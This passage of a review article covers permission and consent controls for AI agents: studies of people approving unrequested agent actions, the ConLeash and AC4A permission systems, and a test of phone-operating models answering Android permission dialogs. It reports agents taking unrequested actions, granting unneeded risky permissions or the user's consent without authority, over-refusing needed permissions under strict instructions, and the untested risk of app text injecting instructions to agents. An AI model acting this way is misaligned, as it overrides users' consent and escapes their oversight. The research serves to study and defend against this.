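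The second group's results are just as discouraging for human approval. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. No money or private data was at risk in the simulation, so people might refuse more actions in real use.

Yan also built a program that sorts real tools into such categories from their names, descriptions and input formats. With this sorting, a user's "never" rule for one kind of action would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that performed it. The test used ordinary descriptions, and a server that lied about its tools could presumably get more of them past the rule.

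### Phone remedies with agent counterparts

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program between the agent application and its tool servers that brings something like the phone's photo picker to tool approval. When an agent searches a sales folder for prices, many applications offer to allow the search tool once or always, and "always" also covers a later search of the user's whole home folder. ConLeash offers to allow searches of only the file or folder involved, and asks again when a call goes outside the chosen limit.

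ConLeash uses a language model to identify what each call reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and whether the tool changes anything. An ordinary program then compares this with the user's earlier choices. The user can also write a fixed rule, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients, and ConLeash enforces it even if the agent compresses the file first.

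The researchers replayed 50 real sessions with 1,435 tool calls and counted 291 calls that went beyond the user's earlier consent. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's automatic mode caught six, and a lasting "always allow" caught none. The test favours ConLeash because the researchers defined a violation by the same limits that ConLeash enforces, whereas the automatic mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, a difference they acknowledge. The paper's headline delay of 8.2 milliseconds per call covers only the final comparison. The language model's part takes another 4.69 seconds unless ConLeash can prepare it in advance.

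In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary buttons. Each of ConLeash's permissions had a limit, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that participants were less cautious. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Before the study, 13 had said that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. These figures show that people will use narrower choices if an application offers them. They don't show that people refuse a harmful request when ConLeash asks again, and Yan's results suggest that many would approve it.

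ConLeash is also weaker than a phone's photo picker. The picker gives the app only the chosen photo, whereas ConLeash checks a call's arguments and then relies on the server to follow them. Li and colleagues exclude malicious servers from the threats they consider. A malicious server could receive a request to search one folder and read another unless something like AgentBound's container stopped it.

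*AC4A* (2026) lets the user describe the item instead, for example by asking for "access to calendar for July". The system turns the request into a permission that the user can review and change. If two permissions overlap, removing one may not end the access, and the user has to notice this.

The other phone remedies have closer counterparts, but the evidence for them is thinner.

| Phone remedy | Agent counterpart | Evidence from people |
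|---|---|---|
| Asking in context | A prompt before each tool call | Participants in Yan's study blocked 60% of unrequested actions |
| Giving reasons | A description of what the action will do | An experiment with four kinds of prompt |
| One-time grants | "Allow once" | Widely offered, but many people choose "always" to avoid more prompts |
| Choosing the item | Limits by file, folder or recipient | 16 people used and mostly preferred them |

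On a phone, a request in context follows something the user has just done. An agent's request comes at a point in its own work, when the user may be doing something else, so the prompt has to supply the context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four prompts, using 80 volunteers and 960 decisions. Two of the prompts contain the same facts, but one lists them by time and the other groups them by their combined consequences. Comparing these two separates the effect of better organisation from that of extra information. With 20 people for each prompt, the study could reliably detect only large differences.

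### When the agent answers the prompt

Some agents operate a phone through its screen, so they encounter the permission dialogs that Android shows to people. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond. The researchers gave each agent 67 ordinary tasks in five apps and displayed an imitation permission dialog at the third step. They ran every task with four kinds of request, ranging from necessary for the task to irrelevant and risky. For instance, a clock app might ask for notifications to sound an alarm, or for the microphone to let the user stop the alarm by voice. Three outside experts checked how the requests were classified.

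| Model | Needed permissions granted | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed, with strict instructions | Unneeded, with strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0% |

Under the strict instructions, which were to deny any permission the task did not strictly need, the models refused nearly all the unneeded permissions but also most of the needed ones. Some other instructions worked well for particular models on a small set of calendar tasks, but none worked reliably for all four models.

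The agents' answers also depended on the task they were doing. In one dialog, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which makes little sense. The agents granted the request in 6 of 41 trials while playing music and in 43 of 56 while using the calendar. They seem to have given more weight to whether the app matched the task than to the reason in the dialog.

The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that agents decide worse than people, who also approve most requests. The dialogs were imitations, and all four models are less capable than the strongest ones now available.

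When an agent answers a permission prompt, the answer no longer shows that the user agreed, even if the agent always chooses correctly. Android's runtime prompt works because an app cannot answer its own request, and the person who owns the data can. If an agent taps "Allow", Android still enforces the permission, but it records a choice that the user never made and applies it to the app's later requests. The user may not know that the dialog appeared. Pickers have the same problem, because a tap on a photo shows what the user wants to share only if the user made the tap.

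Studies of phone permissions have measured how well people understand the wording of a dialog, but an agent can understand it perfectly and still lack the authority to agree. Refusing may also prevent the agent from finishing its task. Some Android apps display their own explanation before the system's dialog, and a dishonest developer could put instructions to the agent there. The study didn't test this.

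Its researchers suggest having one part of the system carry out the task and another decide on permissions, approving only clearly low-risk requests and passing the rest to the user. They haven't tested this design. It would restore the user's consent, but the user would again have to answer prompts for work the agent does while the phone is in a pocket.
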